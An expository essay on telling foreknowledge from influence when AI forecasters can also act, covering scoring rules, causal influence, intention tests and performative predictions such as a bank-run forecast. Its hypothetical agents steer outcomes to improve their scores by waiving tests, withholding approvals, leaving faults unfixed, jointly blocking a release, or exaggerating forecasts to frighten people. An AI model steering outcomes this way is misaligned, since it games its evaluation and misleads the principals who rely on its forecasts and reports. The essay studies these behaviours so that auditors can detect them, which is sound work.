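# Telling foreknowledge from influence when AI forecasters also act

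## Forecast scores and their assumption that the forecaster cannot affect the event

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that a forecaster assigns to an event before anyone knows the outcome, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. A single forecast can hardly be right or wrong, since rain after a 30% forecast is only mildly surprising. People who depend on forecasts therefore grade the forecaster over many events with a scoring rule, a formula that turns each stated probability and outcome into points.

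The scoring formulas in common use date from the 1950s and suit a forecaster who cannot affect the event, such as a meteorologist predicting the weather. AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people, and some can also run software tools, send messages or spend money. Such a system can get a good score in two ways. It can know how the event would have gone anyway (foreknowledge), or it can change the outcome through its own actions (influence). The score is the same either way because it depends only on the stated probability and the outcome.

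An *acting forecaster* is a person or AI system that gives probabilities for events and can also take actions that affect them. The *principal* is whoever asks for the forecast, scores it and may act on it. Suppose a company puts an AI agent, the acting forecaster, in charge of a software project. The agent assigns tasks, merges code, decides which tests must pass and reports to a manager, who is the principal. On Monday the manager asks how likely the release is to ship by Friday, and on Saturday the company scores the agent's answer.

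### Calibration and proper scoring rules

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of forecasting systems that use large language models, expresses an event forecast as an estimate of P(Z = 1 | I). Z is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and I is the information available before the forecast. The question also needs a resolution rule and a date. For the release, somebody has to decide beforehand whether a version sent to ten test customers counts as shipping.

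A forecaster is *calibrated* if events happen as often as its probabilities imply. For example, about 70% of the weeks in which the agent says 70% should end in a release. Calibration is a weak requirement, because if the team ships in 60% of weeks, an agent that says 60% every Monday is perfectly calibrated but tells the manager nothing about the current week. The manager also wants *sharpness*, meaning probabilities close to 0 or 1 wherever the evidence allows. Xu and colleagues, following the statistical literature, take the goal to be sharp forecasts subject to calibration.

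Scoring rules combine both qualities in one number. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes scoring as a contract in which a principal and a forecaster agree beforehand on a formula that determines the forecaster's payment from its forecast and the outcome. The rule is *proper* if a forecaster maximises its expected payment by stating what it believes, and *strictly proper* if every other report gives a lower expected payment.

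Two strictly proper rules cover most practice. The *Brier score* is −(p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is the outcome, 1 or 0. The *log score* is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually occurred. Higher is better for both, and 0 is perfect. (Many papers drop the minus sign and count losses, so that lower is better.)

Suppose the agent believes that the release has a 70% chance of shipping. It may report any probability p. If the release ships, the Brier score is −(1 − p)², and if it slips, the score is −p². The table gives the expected score for four reports under this rule and under another that looks just as reasonable, the negative of the distance between p and the outcome.

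| Report p | Brier score | Log score | Minus plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.69 | −0.50 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | −0.61 | −0.42 |
| 0.9 | −0.25 | −0.76 | −0.34 |
| 1.0 | −0.30 | −∞ | −0.30 |

The agent does best by reporting 0.7 under the Brier and log scores, but by claiming certainty under plain distance. A principal who paid by plain distance would therefore get many forecasts of 0% and 100%. Of the two proper rules, the log score punishes false certainty much more harshly, because a forecaster receives an infinite penalty if an event it called impossible happens.

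### Divergence and entropy

The Brier result holds for any belief, and the algebra takes one line. Let q be the probability of the event and p the report. The expected loss, which is the Brier score with its sign reversed, is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² is the *divergence*, the price of stating something other than the true probability. It vanishes when p = q, which is why honesty wins. The term q(1 − q) is the *entropy* of the event, and p does not appear in it. It is the loss that remains when the forecast is exactly right. (The log score splits in the same way, with different expressions for the two parts.)

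A perfect forecaster therefore scores better on more predictable events. Its expected loss is 0.25 on a coin toss, 0.09 on an event with a 90% chance of happening and about 0.01 on one with a 99% chance. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post of July 2026, makes the same point about raw accuracy, saying that a perfect hit rate on whether the sun will rise tomorrow should not impress anyone.

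The effect is large in real data. *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?* (Wang, 2026) tested several forecasting methods on questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark that draws on prediction markets and databases. One method, a panel of simulated agents whose forecasts a supervisor combined, had an average Brier loss of 0.017 on 70 questions from the betting site Polymarket and 0.249 on 192 questions from Yahoo Finance. Answering 50% to every question would give a loss of exactly 0.25. Some of the gap may reflect the market prices that the method could use for the Polymarket questions. But much of it must come from the questions themselves, since short-run movements in financial prices are almost as unpredictable as coin tosses and many betting questions are nearly settled when they are asked.

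An outside observer comparing two forecasters who have answered different questions needs to correct for entropy, but an acting forecaster can lower its expected loss by reducing the entropy. Suppose the release stands at 50% on Monday. An agent that reports 50% and leaves the project alone expects a loss of 0.25. If it can waive enough tests to raise the chance to 95%, and then reports 95%, it expects a loss of 0.0475. Both reports are honest, and honest reporting is all that a proper scoring rule is designed to encourage.

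### McCarthy's assumption

The standard theory assumes that forecasters cannot affect the events they predict. In 1956, the computer scientist John McCarthy published an early analysis of rules for paying forecasters. Boeken and colleagues quote its assumption (iv), that neither the forecaster nor the principal "can influence the predicted event", and add that most later work on scoring rules has assumed the same thing without mentioning it.

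The assumption is harmless in the setting McCarthy had in mind. Writing to Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled the problem as one of paying a weatherman. The client wants the weatherman to report his actual probabilities and to carry out whatever experiments the client would think worth their cost. The client then acts, and the payoff depends on both the action and the weather. The theory therefore allows the client to act on the forecast, but it assumes that the action does not change the weather.

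The same letter also considers a case where the assumption fails: a business whose outcome depends entirely on one contractor. McCarthy conjectured that the only way to motivate such a contractor fully is to sell him the business. The agent in charge of the release is much more like the contractor than the weatherman, yet the company scores it by the weatherman's rule. McCarthy offered no theorem for contractors ("it's all programmatic"), and selling the business addresses a lack of effort rather than a misleading forecasting record.

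### Seeing an action and taking it

Stating the assumption exactly requires notation from the theory of causation. P(Y | A) is the probability of Y among the cases in which A is observed to hold. P(Y | do(A)) is the probability of Y if someone intervenes to bring A about, whatever would have happened otherwise. A can be associated with a lower chance of Y even when bringing A about raises that chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all weekly releases run into trouble by midweek. In a troubled week the team drops a feature 80% of the time, and dropping it raises the chance of shipping from 20% to 40%. In a healthy week the team drops a feature only 10% of the time, which raises the chance from 90% to 95%. Then 46% of the weeks with a dropped feature end in a release, against 77% of the weeks without one. A reader of the project log might conclude that dropping features does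 harm, but the gap arises because the team drops features mostly in troubled weeks. If the team dropped a feature every week, 67.5% of weeks would end in a release, compared with 55% if it never dropped one.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives a political example. A forecaster may rightly expect a weak economy in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026, because an already weak economy helped them win. That forecast does not show whether voting for them harms the economy.

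Boeken and colleagues apply the notation to the forecast and write P(Y | do(F)) for the probability of the outcome once the forecaster has issued forecast F. In these terms, McCarthy's assumption is that P(Y | do(F)) is the same for every F, and that P(Y | do(A)) is the same for every action A open to the forecaster or the principal. In the release example, this assumption can fail in three ways.

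- **Being read.** The developers see a forecast of 40% and work through Thursday night, or see 95% and go home early.
- **Guiding a decision.** The manager sees 40% and lends the project two more engineers, or moves the launch to the following month.
- **Acting directly.** The agent merges unfinished work, waives a test or holds back an approval, with no need for anyone to have seen the forecast.

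A single forecast can influence the event by all three routes at once, but the routes call for different remedies. Keeping the forecast secret until Saturday blocks the routes through the developers and the manager but does not limit the agent's own actions.

### AI forecasters in late 2026

This matters mainly because AI systems can both act and forecast well. On standard questions they now forecast about as well as the best people. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The human results in that comparison date from 2024, and the institute had to extrapolate from them. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has a more recent comparison. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval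 Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals had led by about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every individual bot.

Alexander puts general-purpose models only about six months behind the specialised systems. The parity covers plain questions about whether something will happen. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions (if this happens, how likely is that?) about a year earlier, the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them. The experts Alexander spoke to in November still ranked AI below top superforecasters on conditional questions. A manager would need answers to such questions before lending the project two engineers.

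Xu and colleagues describe a forecasting agent as a loop in which a model searches, calls tools, delegates work and updates its notes before it gives a probability. They list the feedback from deployed forecasts to outcomes as a topic for future research. Many agents already hold money. *Astral Codex Ten* relays one founder's account of an AI that turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a large American prediction market. More systematic records show worse results. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, and each lost between 16% and 31% over 57 days in early 2026. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes an agent on a live Polymarket account that has one layer for forecasting and another for trading. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) followed 3,505 agents that traded cryptocurrency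 with their users' real money for 21 days, and found no evidence of skill at predicting the direction of prices.

Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* that customers of the investing app Public can now use AI agents to trade on events such as Federal Reserve decisions, regulatory approvals and a company's quarterly shipments. The agent turns a customer's instructions into fixed rules, which the customer must approve before any trade.

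These agents can do very little to affect the events they bet on. Zhang and colleagues gave their models only a trading interface, web search and a notebook, and judged the stakes too small to move market prices. A model with those tools cannot alter the temperature in Chicago or the outcome of an election, so the setup makes McCarthy's assumption hold fairly well. The agent that runs the release has no such restriction, because its job is to merge code and waive tests.

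## What separates foreknowing an event from causing it

Whether the agent foresaw a release or caused it depends on what would have happened if the agent had behaved differently, so any definition must specify which behavior to compare against. The *default conduct* of an acting forecaster is what it would have done if nobody had asked it for a forecast or scored one. For the agent in charge of the release, that includes a lot of work, such as assigning tasks, merging finished code and running the tests.

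Write a₀ for the default conduct and a₁ for what the agent actually does between Monday and Friday, and let I be the best information that anyone could have had on Monday. The event then has two probabilities:

q₀ = P(Y = 1 | do(a₀), I) and q₁ = P(Y = 1 | do(a₁), I).

*Influence* is the difference q₁ − q₀. *Foreknowledge* is accuracy about how the event would turn out under a₀. The Brier score can measure it, provided the outcome in the formula is the one that would have followed from a₀. *Steering* is influence the forecaster exerts because it improves the forecaster's score.

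Suppose the release has a 70% chance if the agent works as usual. The agent merges an unfinished branch, which raises the chance to 90%, and reports 90%. Its influence is therefore 20 percentage points. Its expected Brier loss is 0.09 when scored on the actual outcome. When scored on the default outcome, meaning what would have happened if the agent had worked as usual, its expected loss is (0.9 − 0.7)² + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.25, the same as for a forecaster who always answers 50%.

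Asking an agent for a forecast can influence the outcome even if the agent doesn't steer the outcome to improve its score. For example, the agent may read the test results more closely than it otherwise would, find a bug, and fix it because it wants the software to work.

### Two agents with the same record

Agent K works at a company where half the releases have a 95% chance of shipping and half have a 5% chance. K can tell from the code which are which. It reports 95% or 5% accordingly and carries on with its usual work.

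Agent S works at a company where every release has a 50% chance of going ahead, and further study on Monday wouldn't improve that estimate. S picks half the releases and raises their chance to 95% by waiving tests, and it lowers the rest to 5% by withholding approvals. It too reports 95% or 5%, and its reports are honest.

In 1,000 releases, each agent can expect to make 500 forecasts of 95%, followed by 475 releases and 25 delays, and 500 forecasts of 5%, followed by 25 releases and 475 delays. The record contains only these pairs of forecasts and outcomes, and both agents draw their pairs from the same distribution. Anything a statistician computes from the record, such as a Brier score, log score or calibration curve, therefore has the same distribution for both agents, so a longer record does not help tell them apart.

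The shipping rate does not reveal S's influence either. It is 50% with or without S's interference, because an influence of +45 points on some releases cancels an influence of −45 points on the others. An auditor therefore has to average the absolute size of the influence.

The agents differ when something prevents their actions from affecting the project, which then proceeds as it would have under the default. The table gives the expected Brier loss.

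| Situation | Agent K | Agent S |
|---|---|---|
| Actions take effect | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| Actions blocked, forecasts unchanged | 0.0475 | 0.4525 |
| Actions blocked, agent knows of the block | 0.0475 | 0.25 |

The loss of 0.4525 in the middle row is much worse than the 0.25 that a forecaster gets by always saying 50%. The extra 0.2025 is the square of S's influence (0.45²), and it arises because S forecast a push that never took effect. S still knows that each release is a coin toss. When it knows that it cannot interfere, it forecasts 50%, and its loss of 0.25 comes entirely from the randomness of the toss. A principal who wants to measure foreknowledge must therefore ask for a forecast of the default outcome or tell the agent about the block. Arranging such *blocked episodes*, in which chance decides whether the agent's actions take effect, is a problem of experimental design.

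### Ability, incentive and intention

S could move the releases, stood to gain by moving them, and moved them for that gain. K may have the same tools and the same scoring contract. If so, neither ability nor incentive distinguishes it from S.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines this incentive exactly. It represents a decision problem as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The diagram has nodes for the agent's decision, the facts of the case and whatever the agent maximises. In the release example, the decision covers both what the agent reports and what it does to the project, and the agent maximises its score. A fact has *value of control* if the agent would do better by setting it at will. The weather has value of control for a weatherman because he would never lose a point if he could choose it. He can't, so this doesn't explain anything he does.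 An *instrumental control incentive* also requires that the decision can affect the fact. A diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through the fact to the score.

We can test for the incentive in a particular case by holding the agent's best policy fixed and replacing only the outcome of the release with the one some other decision would have produced. The incentive exists if this changes the expected score under every best policy the agent could follow. S's best policy on a given release is to push it to 95% and report 95% (or do the same with 5%), for an expected score of −0.0475. If S still reports 95% but the release goes as it would have without S's influence, the expected score is −0.4525, as calculated in the middle row of the table. The same substitution doesn't change the weatherman's expected score.

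If the waived tests also leave a security hole that doesn't affect the score, the hole is a side effect, and S has no instrumental control incentive to leave it. Using the diagram requires knowing which way the arrows run, and as Everitt and colleagues say, it shows whether an incentive is possible but not how strong it is.

They also suggest how to remove such an incentive. A recommender system rewarded for clicks has an incentive to change its users' opinions, since emotional users, for example, may click more predictably. The designers could instead reward it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the users' original preferences. Changing a user's opinions would then not increase its reward. Similarly, S could be scored against an estimate of how each release would have gone by default. This works only if the estimate describes the default. A click model that reflects the effects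 of earlier manipulation would reward further manipulation.

An incentive does not show that anyone acted on it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines an outcome as intended if another action would have been just as good had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He intended to collect the money, because he would have had no reason to start the fire if the insurer had been going to pay anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still have started the fire if the car had been going to burn anyway.

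By this criterion, S intended its releases to ship. If a release had been just as likely to ship with its tests in place, S would have got the same score without waiving them. But an agent may also intend a release to ship because the manager asked for it, and that is not steering. To identify steering, we have to apply the criterion to the score. If the agent were certain that it would get the same score whatever it did, S would have no reason to waive a test, but an agent that cared only about pleasing the manager would still waive it.

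Motives can overlap, and Ward and colleagues deal with this by looking for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make the alternative as good. If the manager's approval and the score would each have been reason enough for an agent to waive the tests, the smallest set contains both. The agent therefore counts as intending the score, and so as having a steering motive. But it would have waived the tests without any scoring, so its default conduct was the same and its influence was zero.

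Nobody can read an AI system's motives directly, so the paper also gives a behavioural version of the test, which guarantees the outcome and checks whether the system changes what it does. In the video game CoinRun, earlier researchers had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put a coin right in front of it, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not its aim. An agent trained with coins in varied places did change course. When GPT-4, a model from 2023, was instructed to make a user say "banana", it stopped trying once the user had said it, but kept trying after the user said "apple".

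One of Ward and colleagues' cases shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues point out that the extra sentence may instead have made the model recognise for the first time what it was translating. A manager who tells S that this week's forecast will not count runs the same risk, because S may also learn from the message that someone is checking.

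### Hard cases

A doctor forecasts a 90% chance that a patient will recover, and she treats him. Without treatment, his chance would be 30%. The treatment causes the recovery in any ordinary sense, but she would have treated him even if nobody had wanted a forecast. Her influence, as defined here, is therefore zero, and her forecast shows foreknowledge of a recovery that depends partly on her routine work.

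An AI can forecast a bad outcome and cause it without intending it. Ward and colleagues describe a robotic surgeon that operates on a patient who has little chance of surviving the operation and none without it. The patient dies from the surgery. Even if the surgeon had forecast the death and earned a good score, it would not have intended the death, because withholding surgery was still worse than operating even though the patient was certain to die without it. A doctor who would normally operate but refuses in order to protect her forecasting record is steering the outcome. If the operation would raise the patient's chance of survival from 1% to 50%, refusing lowers her expected loss from 0.25 to about 0.01, and her influence on the patient's survival is −49 percentage points.

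That doctor steers by leaving something undone, and a software agent can do the same. On Monday the agent finds a fault that leaves the release with a 10% chance. Ordinarily it would repair the fault within an hour and raise the chance to 80%, but this time it reports 10% and leaves the fault alone. Its influence is −70 percentage points. Philosophers still debate whether an omission is an action, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action has a section on the question. The definition of influence does not depend on the answer, because it compares two courses of conduct and either may consist of doing nothing.

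An insider who knows something and does nothing may have no influence on the outcome. For example, an engineer might learn that a supplier has withdrawn a licence without which the release cannot ship. She reports a 2% chance that it will ship and goes on with her work. If she would never have been the one to raise the matter, this is pure foreknowledge, whether or not it would be fair for her to bet on it. But if she would ordinarily have told the manager, and the manager could have found another supplier, her silence affects the outcome, just as the unrepaired fault did.

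Measuring each agent's influence separately can miss what agents do jointly. Suppose a release needs approval from agents A and B. Both would ordinarily approve, and the release would then have a 90% chance of going ahead. Instead, both withhold approval and it doesn't go ahead. Given B's decision, A's approval would have changed nothing, so A's influence is zero, and the same is true of B. Yet together they lowered the chance of release by 90 percentage points. An auditor therefore has to compute influence for the pair as well as for each agent, especially when the agents are copies of one model or share a score.

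The theory of intention produces a similar gap. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent does not intentionally cause an outcome that would be the same under every policy available to it. But their main definition uses the agent's own beliefs, so if A expected B to approve, A intended the failure even though its refusal made no difference. Strictly speaking, A tried to steer the outcome but had no influence on it. A principal deciding whether to keep using A would want to know about the attempt.

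### The choice of default

In most of these cases, the verdict depended on which default the agent's action was compared with. For example, a release might have a 50% chance of shipping if the agent does nothing, 80% if it does its ordinary work, and 95% if it also waives the tests. If the agent waives the tests, its influence is 45 percentage points compared with inaction and 15 compared with ordinary work. If the default is instead whatever the agent was instructed to do, and its manager told it to ship no matter what, its influence is zero.

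Inaction is the easiest default to specify, but measured against it, the doctor has a large influence when she does her normal job, and the agent that left the fault unrepaired has none. A default based on instructions is useful for assigning blame, but it does not help a manager who allowed the agent to waive tests and still wants to know whether it can forecast.

An agent's ordinary conduct is the default that best fits the question, but it is also the hardest to observe. An agent trained to earn good forecasting scores may have no habits that predate the scoring. An agent that knows how its principal measures the default could also waive tests every week, whether or not anyone scores it, which would reduce its measured influence to zero.

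Ward and colleagues' definition of intention requires the same choice. It compares the agent's policy with a reference set of policies the agent could have followed instead, but does not specify the set. If the set includes sabotage, even K, which only did its usual work, counts as intending its 95% releases to ship, because sabotage would have been just as good for its score if they were going to ship anyway. If the set excludes sabotage and other interference, K does not count as intending them to ship.

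The right default can't be derived mathematically, so the principal has to choose one and should write it down before the forecast, along with the resolution rule. For the release, the default might be that the agent runs every test, merges only reviewed code and repairs the faults it finds. The principal can then measure influence against that default, although it may differ from what the agent would have done.

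### Forecasting one's own choices

An agent that has not yet decided whether to waive the tests must also forecast its own decision before it can give a single probability for the release. Suppose the release has a 95% chance of happening if the agent waives the tests and a 50% chance if it does not. If w is the probability that the agent will waive them, the probability of the release is 0.95w + 0.5(1 − w).

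People usually know what they are going to do without studying the evidence. In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe distinguished predictions from expressions of intention, but denied that our intuitive grasp of the difference was enough to base a theory on. The same words can express either. In an example from *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, "I am going to fail this exam" could come from a student who has not studied or from one who plans to hand in a blank paper. The first can cite evidence, while the second can give a reason for acting. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, the mark of an expression of intention is that the question "Why?" applies to it in the sense that asks for such a reason.

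Anscombe also held that agents know what they are doing "without observation". S has something like this knowledge when it gives a release a 95% chance, because it bases that figure on its decision to waive the tests rather than on signs of success in the code. In everyday speech, S knew that the release would probably ship, so the definition of foreknowledge has to refer to the default. The two kinds of statement also need different corrections when they are wrong. If K's releases slip too often, K should revise its beliefs, but if S's do, S may only need to push harder to ship them.

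Some philosophers deny that an agent can assign a probability to a choice while making it. Wolfgang Spohn proposed a version of this view in 1977, and Isaac Levi gave it the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction. *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) distinguishes the weak thesis that someone choosing among options must regard each of them as a serious possibility from the strong thesis that they should assign no probabilities to the individual options.

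Levi argues for the strong thesis with a bet. Suppose you prefer option a to option b and are offered a bet that pays $10 if you choose a. You can choose a and take the bet, so you should be willing to pay anything up to $10 for it. If your betting rate measures your degree of belief, you are certain that you will choose a. Then b is not a serious possibility, and by the weak thesis it was never an option. The same reasoning removes every option you would reject, so the theory of rational choice has nothing left to rule out. Levi concludes that you should not assign probabilities to your own choices. He does not call these probabilities incoherent and says an agent may have them, but he considers them a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation.

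Liu and Price (2019) observe in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* that a bet on your own current choice adds a prize to one of the options, so it doesn't show what you believed. Something similar happens when a principal scores an agent's forecasts of its own decisions. An agent that is indifferent between waiving the tests and keeping them can report 100% for either, do what it reported, and get a perfect score.

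In replies to Levi that Liu and Price quote at length, James Joyce accepts that such bets fail to measure belief. He thinks this makes the probabilities hard to measure, but not illegitimate. He agrees that "I will probably do it, so I should" is always a fallacy, and he doesn't use an act's probability to calculate its value. But he thinks agents need beliefs about their decisions to understand how their own actions come about. Under the right conditions, these beliefs are self-fulfilling. As an agent comes to see an option as better, it grows more confident that it will decide on that option, and this growing confidence is itself evidence that it will. A deliberating agent may therefore set aside its past record when it considers what it is about to do.

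In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Alan Hájek (2016) rejects the thesis more bluntly. He replies to the arguments for it and warns that gaps in an agent's probabilities would threaten much of probability theory. One of his objections applies directly to forecasters that also act. In his example, he is deciding between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he cannot have a probability for going to Iraq, he cannot have one for his wife's worrying either. By the same logic, an agent still thinking about the tests would have no probability to report for the release. Hájek also finds it odd that onlookers may forecast his choice when he, who has better evidence, may not.

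Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, answer that such gaps are common and harmless. When a detective who was 75% sure that the butler did it thinks through new evidence, she has suspended her old probability and does not yet have a new one. They think the dispute is largely about which mental states count as beliefs. They add that an agent could carry a digital assistant that forecasts the agent's choices from past behaviour, so that the two together would have no gap. Outside forecasters may also face a limit. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) claims that nobody can always predict a free agent's choice, even with full information about the agent and its situation, and even if the agent does not choose at random.

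Past behaviour still matters, but an agent should use it differently from an observer. Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, compares two would-be marathon runners. One has kept 30% of her past exercise resolutions, and the other has a 30% chance of winning a place by lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. But the first runner makes a mistake if she treats her resolution like a lottery ticket, because she decides whether to give up. She should use her record to plan, for instance by finding people to train with. An agent that tells its manager "30%, judging by past releases" makes the same mistake if it chose not to finish the other 70%.

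Much of this disagreement disappears if the manager asks for the release's chances under each of the agent's options. Levi objects to unconditional probabilities for one's own options, and Frank Ramsey held that one can have a degree of belief in a result given an action without having one in the action itself. An undecided agent can therefore say that the release has a 95% chance if the agent waives the tests and a 50% chance if it doesn't. The manager then learns what the agent knows about the software and can see that 45 percentage points depend on a decision the agent hasn't made yet.

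## Forecasts that change the outcome by being read

A forecaster can change an event without using tools, because people may react to the forecast itself. A *performative forecast* is one that changes the probability of the event by becoming known.

Let f(p) be the probability of the event after people have read a forecast of p. For tomorrow's weather, f(p) does not depend on p. For a release, it may rise with p because a confident forecast encourages the team, or fall because the team relaxes. A forecast is a *fixed point* if f(p) = p, meaning it is still correct after people react to it. An honest forecaster who knows people will read the forecast therefore has to report a fixed point, if there is one.

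### Whether a public forecast can be correct

Social scientists worried that forecasts could change outcomes long before AI forecasters existed. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces the question to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it false. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite case, the self-fulfilling prophecy, which comes true because people believe it. His best-known example was a sound bank that fails because a rumour of insolvency leads its depositors to withdraw their money.

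In 1954 Herbert Simon, for elections, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, for social events in general, showed that a forecast can influence people and still be correct. They used a fixed-point theorem from topology, but a sketch is enough for a single yes-or-no event. Let f(p) be the event's probability once the forecast p is published, plotted against p on a unit square with the diagonal f(p) = p. The curve starts on or above the diagonal at p = 0, since no probability is below 0, and ends on or below it at p = 1, since none is above 1. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is correct. However, Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved model economies a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data.

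Reactions jump when people act on thresholds. *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction*, an April talk by Boeken (2026), gives an example about Covid-19. Officials intervene if the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%. The chance is 25% if they intervene and 80% if they don't. A forecast above 50% therefore makes the true chance 25%, and a forecast of 50% or less makes it 80%. No forecast matches the chance it produces, so there is no fixed point. A forecaster who wants the best expected Brier score will say 50%, which scores 0.25 whatever happens, even though the true chance will then be 80%.

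Randomising can hide the problem. Suppose the forecaster says 50% in 5 cases out of 11 and 51% in the other 6. Officials intervene in those 6, and outbreaks follow in (5 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.25)/11 = 50% of the cases. An auditor who groups the 50% and 51% forecasts together sees almost perfect calibration. Perdomo proves that a learning algorithm can find randomised forecasts that pass many rich families of calibration tests, however abruptly people react. The algorithm needs only a record of past forecasts and outcomes, and its error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. But such forecasts can match the outcomes on average while explaining none of the variation in them. Perdomo also points out that someone who looks only at the data might conclude that the forecaster had no influence.

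### A bank run with three correct forecasts

There can also be too many fixed points. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability that a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers use the number to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the probability of a run becomes

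f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

One of the brackets is zero when p is 10%, 60% or 90%, so at those values the chance of a run equals the forecast. Between 10% and 60%, a run is somewhat less likely than forecast (a forecast of 30% leads to a chance of 24.6%), and between 60% and 90% it is somewhat more likely.

All three fixed points have zero divergence, so their scores differ only in entropy, p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at both 10% and 90% and 0.24 at 60%. A forecaster optimizing its Brier score will therefore never publish 60%. The score gives it no reason to choose 10% over 90%, although depositors would certainly prefer 10%.

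Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under every strictly proper scoring rule, the middle fixed point has a lower expected score than at least one of the fixed points on either side of it. Under any such rule, the expected score of an honest report is a strictly convex function of the event's probability. Each point on a strictly convex curve lies below the straight line between any two points on either side of it, so it must be lower than at least one of them.

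The forecaster can do even better by reporting dishonestly. The table compares the three fixed points with the best report near 0% and the best report near 100%, calculated from the same formula.

| Report | Chance of a run | Divergence | Entropy | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.003 | 0.075 | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
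| 100% | 94.6% | 0.003 | 0.051 | 0.054 |

The forecaster scores best by reporting that a run is certain. This slightly overstates the chance of a run, but it frightens enough depositors to make the outcome more predictable than any honest forecast would. Under the log score, which penalizes false certainty infinitely, the best report is instead about 97%, and a run then happens about 94% of the time.

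### How far the best report is from the truth

The bank run is no special case. Start from the honest forecast of 90% and exaggerate by one percentage point. The extra fear lowers the entropy by about 0.005. The divergence rises by only about 0.00001, because it is the square of a very small error. A small exaggeration therefore almost always pays. For the Brier score, the exceptions are a fixed point at exactly 50%, where a small shift hardly changes the entropy, and a fixed point where a slightly different forecast would have no effect on people. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if chance picks the reaction f from a sufficiently smooth spread of possibilities, the probability of such a coincidence is zero. (The theorem covers forecasts strictly between 0% and 100%.)

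They also show that no strictly proper rule avoids the problem altogether. In a world where every forecast comes true exactly, some forecast p′ has a better expected score than a given forecast p\*, because the honest-score curve is not flat. If outcomes then shift very slightly towards p\*, it becomes the only fixed point, but the scores barely change, so p′ still has the better expected score.

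The size of the error depends on how strongly the forecast affects people. Suppose a release has a 70% chance of shipping if the agent reports 70%, and each ten percentage points added to the report raise that chance by two points. The agent then minimizes its expected Brier loss by reporting 76.7%, which makes the true chance 71.3%. This report is about 5.3 points too high, yet it lowers the expected loss only from 0.210 to 0.207.

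Oesterheld and colleagues bound this gap. At the best report, moving towards the truth cannot improve the score. The gain in accuracy from such a move depends on how sharply the honest-score curve bends, and the cost in predictability depends on the curve's slope and on the strength of the forecast's effect. The error is therefore at most

strength of the effect × slope of the curve ÷ curvature of the curve.

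The strength of the effect is the largest change in f(p) per unit change in p, which is 0.2 in the release example. Under the Brier score, the slope divided by the curvature equals the report's distance from 50%. For a report of 76.7%, the bound is therefore 0.2 × 26.7, or 5.3 points, which is exactly the error. No report is more than 50 points from 50%, so the Brier error is never more than half the strength. Under the log score, the error is at most about 0.22 times the strength.

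Given the formula, one remedy is a scoring rule whose curve bends very sharply compared with its slope. This works for yes-or-no events. If the slope at p is e^(Kp), the slope divided by the curvature is 1/K everywhere, so a large K makes the error as small as the principal likes. But the stakes then vary enormously with the probability. If the strength is 0.5 and the principal wants errors below one percentage point, K must be 50, and a small misstatement lowers the expected score about 4,000 times as much when the true chance is 67% as when it is 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the stakes vary exponentially under every rule with such a guarantee, and they expect an AI trained on one to become much worse at the probabilities that carry little weight. A rule with slope e^(Kp) also still lets the forecaster choose the fixed point that gives it the highest expected score, which in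 the bank run example is the honest forecast of 90%.

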